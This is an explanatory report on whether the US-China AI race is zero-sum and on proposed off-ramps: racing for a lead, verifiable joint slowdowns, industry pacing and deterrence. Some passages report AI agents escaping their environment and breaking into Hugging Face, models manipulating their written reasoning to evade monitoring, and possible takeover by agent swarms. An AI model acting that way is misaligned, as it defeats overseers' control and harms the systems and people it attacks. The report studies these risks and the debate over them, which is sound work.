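# Zero-sum framing of the AI race and the search for a safe off-ramp between great powers

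## What zero-sum competition and an off-ramp mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, most of them American, are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically and militarily relevant thinking work as well as people. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which AI is far better than people at nearly all thinking tasks. Many officials and company leaders describe the competition as a race that one country must win and the other lose. Others, including some at the same companies, fear that racing could end in disaster for both countries, and want a way to slow down that neither government would regret taking.

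On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

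Bessent and the employees both see a reason not to slow down alone. The employees wrote that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", in the text that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Bessent thinks that slowing alone is a losing move, so he concludes that the United States has to keep going, while the employees conclude that somebody should build the means for everyone to slow at once. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This claim about the stakes is separate from his prediction that China won't pause, and someone could accept the prediction but doubt that falling behind would be so terrible.

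### Zero-sum, exactly

A contest between two sides is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both than another. The two payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. (Strictly speaking, that makes the contest "constant-sum", but subtracting half the total from each side's payoff makes every total zero without changing either side's preferences.) The table compares a contest of this kind with one in which both sides can lose. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives the American payoff before the Chinese one.

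| Outcome | Constant-sum contest | Contest with a possible shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| United States first | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Level finish | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| China first | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both lose control of the technology | cannot happen | −20, −20 |

In the constant-sum contest, every pair of payoffs totals 10. Any change in outcome helps one country exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the two governments have nothing to negotiate about. The possible disaster gives them a reason to negotiate, even though they still disagree completely about who should come first.

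Suppose that racing at full speed gives each country an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average, and carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −20 to each. Each country then expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5. If slowing down together cuts the chance of disaster to 2 percent and keeps the odds of winning even, both countries are better off, because each expects 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−20) = 4.5.

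This result depends partly on the assumption of even odds. Suppose instead that the United States is ahead and would win four out of five races that end without disaster. Racing is then worth 5.2 to the United States and −0.2 to China. A slowdown that let China draw level would be worth 4.5 to each, and Washington would be right to refuse it. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would be worth about 7.4 to the United States and 1.6 to China, which is better than racing for both. So the terms of a slowdown matter as well as the size of the danger. President Trump's stated objection is about the terms. He has said that slowing down would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*.

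Some writers deny that the contest has the structure of a race. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that a two-party race is over something rivalrous, meaning that the two parties cannot both enjoy it at once, and that AI models mostly are not rivalrous. OpenAI can shut Chinese users out of its products, but one person's use of a model hardly stops another's, and anyone can download and run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

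This seems right about AI as a product. It is a weaker reply to people worried about military power, because they care about the lead itself, and two countries cannot both be ahead. The same technology can benefit every country in medicine and give one an advantage over another in cyberwarfare, and much of the argument over whether "the AI race" is zero-sum comes from people picturing different uses.

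Eight days after saying that the country could not pause, Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A strictly zero-sum contest would have no shared risks, so his statement suggests that the US government doesn't regard the contest as purely zero-sum either.

### Absolute and relative gains

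A government that cares about absolute gains will accept a deal worth 3 to itself and 5 to its rival, because the deal leaves it better off. A government that cares about relative gains may reject the same deal because its rival gains more.

Most governments care about both absolute and relative gains. To model this, let a country's score be its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's payoff, where *k* runs from 0 (only absolute gains count) to 1 (only the gap counts). When *k* = 1 for both countries, their scores always sum to zero, since (x − y) + (y − x) = 0. **Pure concern for relative gains therefore makes any contest zero-sum**, whatever the technology is like.

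A government that cared only about the gap would also be indifferent between a level finish and the table's disaster, which is absurd. The gap is zero in both, because each country gets −20 in the disaster. For any *k* below 1, the level finish is better. So even a very competitive government has a reason to avoid the disaster, though a high *k* makes it harder to satisfy with any particular deal.

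Chip exports illustrate the difference between absolute and relative gains. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI processors to China, with a 25 percent fee on every sale. Critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong reply that this sort of trade brings Americans cheaper electronics and gives Washington leverage over countries that depend on its technology. The critics can accept that households gain in absolute terms and still fear that China will gain more in the areas that matter most, and could later use that advantage to coerce others. On that reading, relative gains matter because they could lead to absolute losses in the future. How seriously to take this concern depends on what a lead in AI would let a country do.

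### The security dilemma

Two countries can also end up racing when neither wants to beat the other. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and so provoke a response. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

AI is prone to this because many of its uses are both defensive and offensive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). American officials can see such a model as a way to repair American networks, but Chinese officials have to consider that it could break into Chinese ones, and they have no way to verify American intentions. The prudent Chinese response is to build a similar model,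 which alarms Washington.

Reassurance can work in a security dilemma if it takes a form the other side has reason to believe, but it is useless in a zero-sum contest because the rival really does want what you have. The two look much alike from the outside, since both produce the same budgets and speeches.

### Two races at once

"The AI race" refers to more than one competition. The US and Chinese governments are competing with each other, and so are a handful of companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's AI business in the United States, and DeepSeek and others in China.

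The race between AI companies can be alarming even without reference to China. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI when he announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios. The same month, lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, which the companies could begin without a treaty. Their statement appeared on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

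The main difference between the two races is whether a higher authority can make rules for all the competitors. Congress could bind every American laboratory with one law, and a company that obeyed would know that its domestic rivals faced the same courts. Washington and Beijing have no such authority above them, so each has to rely on what it can observe of the other and how it could respond.

Losing also has different consequences for companies and states. A company that comes second loses customers and investors but can still license its rival's technology or sell itself, while a state in that position may fear that its rival will be able to dictate terms to it. However, companies have to deal with competition law, which states do not. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated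 slowdown.

The race between the United States and China also limits what can be done about the race between companies. American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Axios reported that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. If they are right, a pact among American companies could slow development only for about as long as the American lead lasts, and any longer slowdown would require China's agreement. An agreement between the two governments would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing unless each government also enforced it at home.

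### Partial restraint and off-ramps

Partial restraint is any limit short of a full stop, such as slower development, a ceiling on how capable a system may become, or a pause of a few months. The July statement is an example. Its signers used "pace" to mean deliberate control over the speed of frontier development. Mowshowitz stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now.

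An off-ramp is a sequence of steps by which rivals can leave a race without either one becoming exposed or humiliated. These steps matter because agreeing on the outcome may not be enough. Two governments might both prefer a world with slower AI development and still refuse to start slowing down, because each fears the months in which it has slowed and the other has not.

A safe off-ramp must leave neither side exposed at any step. If the United States halved its largest training runs in January and China followed in June, the United States would be worse off for five months than if it had never signed an agreement. Small matched steps shorten that period, but they don't remove every asymmetry, since a freeze favours whichever country is ahead when it begins.

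Each side must also be able to see that the other is complying. A government that can't tell whether its rival has really stopped or is continuing in secret has to plan for the second possibility, and the rival will see that planning as cheating.

Leaders must also be able to present the steps as something other than defeat, and their past statements make this harder. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." According to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, the speech framed the contest with China as one the United States must win. Trump would therefore need to describe any later limit as compatible with winning. Bessent may have shown how to do this two days before the speech, when he proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. As Sedensky reported, he called for greater openness between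 "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", so he asked for cooperation while still ranking the two countries.

The two governments agreed that month to a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither committed to slowing development, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### "Super intelligence" in American official language

The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", could mislead. In AI research, superintelligence means an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every area, a sense popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The US government now uses the term for all AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave SI the legal definition that AI already had, as Stanciuc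 (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The order binds only federal agencies, Stanciuc (2026) added in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, China had agreed to use the new term. But the English account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, uses the old term. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". So a promise to discuss the risks of "SI" is a promise to discuss AI in general, and commits neither government to anything about machines that outthink people. This report uses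 "superintelligence", as one word, in the researchers' sense.

### Four positions

One camp wants the United States to get there first, because it thinks a lead in AI would decide so much, and Chinese restraint is so unlikely, that winning is the safest course. A second wants the rivals to hold back together under negotiated limits that governments can check, because it thinks the shared danger outweighs the prize. A third favors deterrence without a treaty, in which each state would threaten to disable any rival project that came too close to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for a state to impose its will despite nuclear weapons. A fourth, which includes Babic and Wong, thinks that leaders have misdescribed the contest and that talk of a race somebody must win helps to produce the race.

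## The case for getting there first

People who want the United States to reach AGI before China often agree that the technology is dangerous. They think losing would be worse. At full strength, their argument goes:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that may soon follow it, will give the first state that builds it a decisive advantage.
2. China's leaders know this, or soon will, and they won't stop.
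3. A Chinese victory would be intolerable.
4. Therefore, slowing down is a greater risk than racing.

The conclusion also depends on how bad a shared disaster would be compared with losing the race. Suppose slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 30 percentage points and lower the chance of a shared disaster by 8. Racing is then the better bet unless the disaster would be more than 3.75 times as bad as losing (30 ÷ 8). Someone who thinks losing control of AI could kill everyone might accept all three premises and still want to slow down.

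### The premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a similar mismatch, because billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in under a decade.

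Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too: better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the argument for racing, agrees that the argument depends on an advantage of this kind. It adds that the jump in capability would have to be sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one.

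Aschenbrenner expects China to race because any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by winning. Each side would therefore be tempted to break a treaty with a secret crash program. He contrasts this with the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so building a few more in secret would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain far more if a lead of a few months were decisive. This is a serious objection to any treaty under which cheating would go unnoticed for months, but it has less force if each side could detect a breakout in time to respond.

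Senator Jim Banks of Indiana warned in March 2026 that if China wins, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to his office's *Exclusive* (2026). Aschenbrenner also worries that a dictatorship could become permanent. Past dictatorships ended, often because soldiers or citizens turned on them, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robot police might never fall. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares this fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice.

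### From essays to official policy

Amodei had already called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the West would permanently hold the position it had at the end of the Cold War. The following month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But as Katzke and Futerman observed that December, the prevailing view in Washington was still that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require rushing to build superintelligence.

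The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was closer to that prevailing view. It described a race for "global dominance" in AI, on the grounds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These are good reasons to want to win, but they don't imply that coming second would be fatal, so they give weaker support to the claim that slowing down is the greater risk.

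Bessent went further in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site that accused him in its headline of talking nonsense, noted that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses. His September statement that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" is almost word for word the second premise, and his claim that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead combines the first and third. In the remarks Axios quoted, he didn't weigh these concerns against the danger of carrying on.

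Bessent later sounded more open to cooperation. In October he criticized AI "alarmism" but conceded that working more closely with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). On 10 November he said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Lawder and Freifeld's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration seems willing to cooperate where doing so would not reduce the American lead.

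### A lead as time to be careful

In a subtler version of the argument, a lead gives a country time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after years of warning about races. Amodei replied that the two positions were consistent. He said that if the countries were nearly even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, but a country well ahead could stop to fix a problem without losing first place.

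Aschenbrenner makes the same point by comparing a lead of two years with one of two months. With two months, there is no margin for safety. With two years, the leader could use part of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly build better successors. It could also move much of its computing power from making systems stronger to alignment research, which aims to make them reliably do what people intend.

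Export controls are meant to protect the lead. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and Amodei considers chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He believes China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and those years will probably be the critical ones. In his view, denying China the hardware would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

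Companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting time on them in data centers abroad, or using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even in 2024, Aschenbrenner doubted that a lack of chips would hold China back for long. He thought China could make adequate chips with older methods, and he pointed out that in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He worried most about theft, because a spy who stole a finished model would immediately erase the lead. On his account, security at the AI companies matters at least as much as customs enforcement.

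The Trump administration has kept strict controls on the most advanced chips but made an exception for Nvidia's H200. Amodei called such sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Supporters of chip sales say that spreading American technology around the world helps America win. The two sides partly disagree about what winning means. A large share of the world chip market may be worth having, but it doesn't give American laboratories time to slow down, because a Chinese laboratory could still train a stronger model while they wait.

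### What six months would buy

Suppose American developers could build some dangerous capability in January, and Chinese developers in July. If the Americans stop for six months of safety work, the two countries get there together. If they stop for nine, China gets there three months before them. Working at half speed for a year would also delay the Americans by six months. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay in total without falling behind, however the leader spreads it out.

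That assumes China keeps to its expected pace. If it moves at *s* times that pace, a lead of *L* months allows a full stop of *L* ÷ *s* months before China catches up. With a six-month lead, the stop could last twelve months if chip controls halved China's speed, but only four if stolen algorithms raised it by half. China might also slow down without new controls if its developers depend on distilling American models, since a pause would leave them with less to copy.

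The leader also has to know how large its lead is. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up the whole lead if it were six months, and would put the United States three months behind if it were three. Amodei wants democracies to slow down and still win comfortably, so they would have to keep some of the lead. If they kept two months, they could slow down by one to four months on Bessent's estimate.

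Using a lead to slow down is in tension with the first premise. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, but the more each month matters, the harder it is to give one up. If leads hardly matter, the United States could slow down without one. The idea works best if falling far behind would be disastrous but a difference of a few months would not.

### Slowing down on both sides

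Amodei has become more open to a joint slowdown. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. By June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a pause, since AI was close to being able to develop itself. He told ABC News on 10 June that "we should be willing to at least try", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). His conditions were that all the relevant players, "including geopolitical adversaries", agree to the pause and that it be verifiable. He also said, "I don't trust China at all", which is consistent with those conditions because verification is most useful between parties who don't trust each other.

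In a September interview, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to Long Yue's Chinese-language report on the interview (2026), he suggested that how fast these evaluators could keep up might help limit the speed of development. Companies would then agree on common release standards, with the government present.

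His essay of the same weekend also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) paraphrases it in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Tighter controls would give the United States more time to slow down alone, but to Beijing they look like a plan to keep China in second place, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

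In December, Amodei still backed a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, as described in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

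Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal too, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. Bessent has made a milder claim about bargaining from strength, that Beijing is interested in guardrails because America is ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Under Aschenbrenner's deal, however, China would depend on a promise that the United States would be powerful enough to break. Aschenbrenner himself expects that states falling behind would be strongly tempted to attack the leader's data centers before its lead became permanent.

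### Would the leader spend its lead?

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that leaders seldom use a lead to be careful. The United States went on building the atomic bomb after learning, late in 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. Today Trump cites American leadership as a reason to avoid guardrails, though in the subtler argument a lead is what lets a country adopt guardrails without falling behind. If the H200 sales help China catch up, Washington is already giving up some of its lead for revenue. Amodei calls this kind of problem a "trap" because AI is so valuable that people find it very hard to impose any restraint on it.

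A defender can reply that the time to use the lead to slow down hasn't come yet. Aschenbrenner wants to slow down at critical moments, and companies have shown some restraint when a danger became concrete. Anthropic never widely released Claude Mythos. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

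These examples are encouraging but small. Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop a company from building the next one, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap. Neither case shows that a government would give up months of a national lead.

A better defense is that, without an agreement, a country with no lead can't risk slowing down at all. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it doesn't make a country that has one more likely to use it to slow down. The plan would be more believable if the government committed in advance to what would trigger a slowdown and how long it would last. Amodei wants a common legal framework to govern the race between companies in democracies, but in January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation.

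## The case for holding back together

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the reasons people give for racing China to superintelligence also make the race too dangerous to run. It accepts their premises that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It derives three dangers from these premises: an attack by the threatened rival, loss of control over the system, and a seizure of power at home.

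### Attack by the rival

If China's leaders saw that an American superintelligence would soon defeat their nuclear deterrent, they would have a strong reason to wreck the project first. Katzke and Futerman think China might launch a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones, and gamble that Washington wouldn't respond with all-out war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing side regularly resorted to force.

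They see only three ways to race without running this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but the project's electricity use and supply chains would make that hard. Or China might think it could still win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If they are right, the comfortable lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to use for safety work is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack.

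The weak step in the argument is the inference that a government with a reason to attack will do so. A government that puts survival first must also fear retaliation. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that the American project will leave it at Washington's mercy, and a 40 percent chance that bombing data centers will start a nuclear war. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should wait. It would also have to guess how close the project was to success, and whether an attack would end the project or merely delay it. The premises therefore raise the chance of an attack without making one likely, though even a small chance of nuclear war is a serious risk to weigh against the benefits of winning.

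### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control both more harmful and more likely. A system that could overwhelm China's armed forces could overwhelm America's too. The likelihood would rise because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, so methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on the next, with little time to find new ones. Racing would also tempt each country to move researchers and chips out of safety work.

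The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood is only comparative. The risk could be higher in a fast race than in a slow one and still be low in both. Katzke and Futerman nonetheless call the probability "high" in their summary, which their argument doesn't establish. Someone who expects control to be easy, perhaps because AI will speed up safety research too, could accept every step of their argument and still want to race.

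### Power at home

If the United States wins the race and keeps control of the system, whoever commands it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country has over China. That would make a coup far easier, and Americans could lose the democracy they had raced to protect from Beijing.

A superintelligence could run the police and the army, so it could give its operators power at home as well as military supremacy abroad. Nobody can police a country with atomic bombs, and nobody used them to take over the US government in the four years after 1945 when the United States was the only nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a country racing in secret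 would take the time to get this right. That is a good objection to a crash program, but a weaker one to a race where courts and legislators can see what developers are doing.

### If the advantage is gradual

If AI improved military power slowly enough for rivals to keep up, China would have no life-or-death reason to attack, so the first danger would mostly disappear. It would remain if slow progress still led to American dominance, because China would have more time to see it coming and intervene.

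If AI advanced without a sudden jump, the argument that such a jump makes control harder would also fail, and a system that escaped control would face others of similar strength. The temptation to neglect safety would remain, because companies compete over small leads too. The danger to democracy would shrink if several organizations had comparable systems, but a government that slowly automated its army and police could become just as hard to remove.

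A gradual advantage also undermines the case for racing, so Katzke and Futerman can still argue that the people most eager to race have the most reason to fear a race. Their argument doesn't apply to officials who want American leadership for the sake of trade, technical standards and ordinary military strength.

The dangers also don't mean that a country should hold back alone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that puts survival first would go ahead. Holding back becomes the better choice only if an agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, or below 15 percent if racing also carries a 5 percent risk of war. An imperfect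 agreement could therefore be worth having, which is one reason Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a problem of trust.

### The companies ask for brakes

AI developers came to a similar view through their own work. By the time Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company put into use. The essay warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them.

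Anthropic wanted the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and said it would expect to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The headline of the *Fortune* report by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, instead said that the company was urging a global pause. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

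*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, similarly asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It left the decision on whether to use those tools for later.

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz relays an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's did.

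The request was modest enough that people who disagreed about what should come next could support it. One OpenAI signer said he was against stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the statement but criticized it for "softpedaling". He thought it should have said plainly that society may need to *stop* before automated research runs out of control.

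### From an option to a slowdown

By September some of the signers wanted more than the option to hold back. On 6 September Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. OpenAI looks for bad intentions mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

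Pachocki says the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. If only careful developers slowed down, the defenders could be left with the weaker systems.

Six days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called outright for a slowdown. He cited how fast AI was improving itself and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers could now learn this from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

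Anthropic committed only to the first step of Dario Amodei's plan, independent evaluators inside companies. This step lets outsiders check a slowdown but doesn't cause one. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, require others to agree. In November he followed up with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

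### Altman's one-page deal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a deal between the American and Chinese presidents. In an interview described by Ma (2026) in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, he said it could fit on one page. The two countries would agree on rules for development, testing and the monitoring of alignment that everyone must meet before proceeding. They or an international body would then check that both were following the rules and that neither was pulling far ahead in the technology.

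Altman was trying to address two fears. Each country worries that the other will get superintelligence first, and both should worry about losing control of it. Shared safety rules address the second fear, but addressing the first requires a limit on how far ahead either country can get. For the United States, which is ahead, that means giving up some of the advantage Trump wants to preserve. The page would be short because it would leave out the hardest parts, such as how much each government could see inside the other's laboratories.

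Neither government took up the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). After the summit that produced the incident channel, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Sam Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" (Stan, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, 2026).

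### Why they say they can't slow down alone

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky on the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." Anthropic had already acknowledged in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but said that this would mostly change who was in front.

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the next one. If it stops, it delays a dangerous capability by two months, until the second company gets there. If a company further back stops, the date doesn't change. The leader's pause would cause a longer delay if the followers were copying it, but the company that stopped would bear nearly all the losses.

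Staying at the frontier also brings influence. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI pursued ever larger computers because it saw no other way to influence the effects of AGI, and that it now focuses on self-improving AI for the same reason. Any company can reason this way, including a reckless one, so the argument would keep them all racing. Pachocki does say that OpenAI will, on its own, withhold further scaling "as needed". A company can slow down alone when one of its own systems looks dangerous, but it can't hold back the rest of the industry by itself.

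The United States has more room to act alone than any one company. *America First*, an essay on American AI policy, calls the United States the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could set the pace by itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China and could come before an international one. The group's earlier proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, had put an international agreement first. Without China's agreement, though, a domestic slowdown could last only about as long as the American lead.

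### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that the companies want restraint only on terms that suit them. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The reply doesn't address Bores's complaint, which is about binding rules, and it fits badly with Pachocki's call for mandatory standards that outside auditors could enforce.

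The lobbying charge is harder to make against Anthropic, which in June called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) instead objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Babic, of the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was a "self-serving" attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead over China.

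In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies that researchers with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

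This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that favor themselves. A slowdown combined with the chip controls Amodei wants would keep Anthropic and the United States in front, and Anthropic credits export controls with helping create the American lead.

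## The case for deterrence without a treaty

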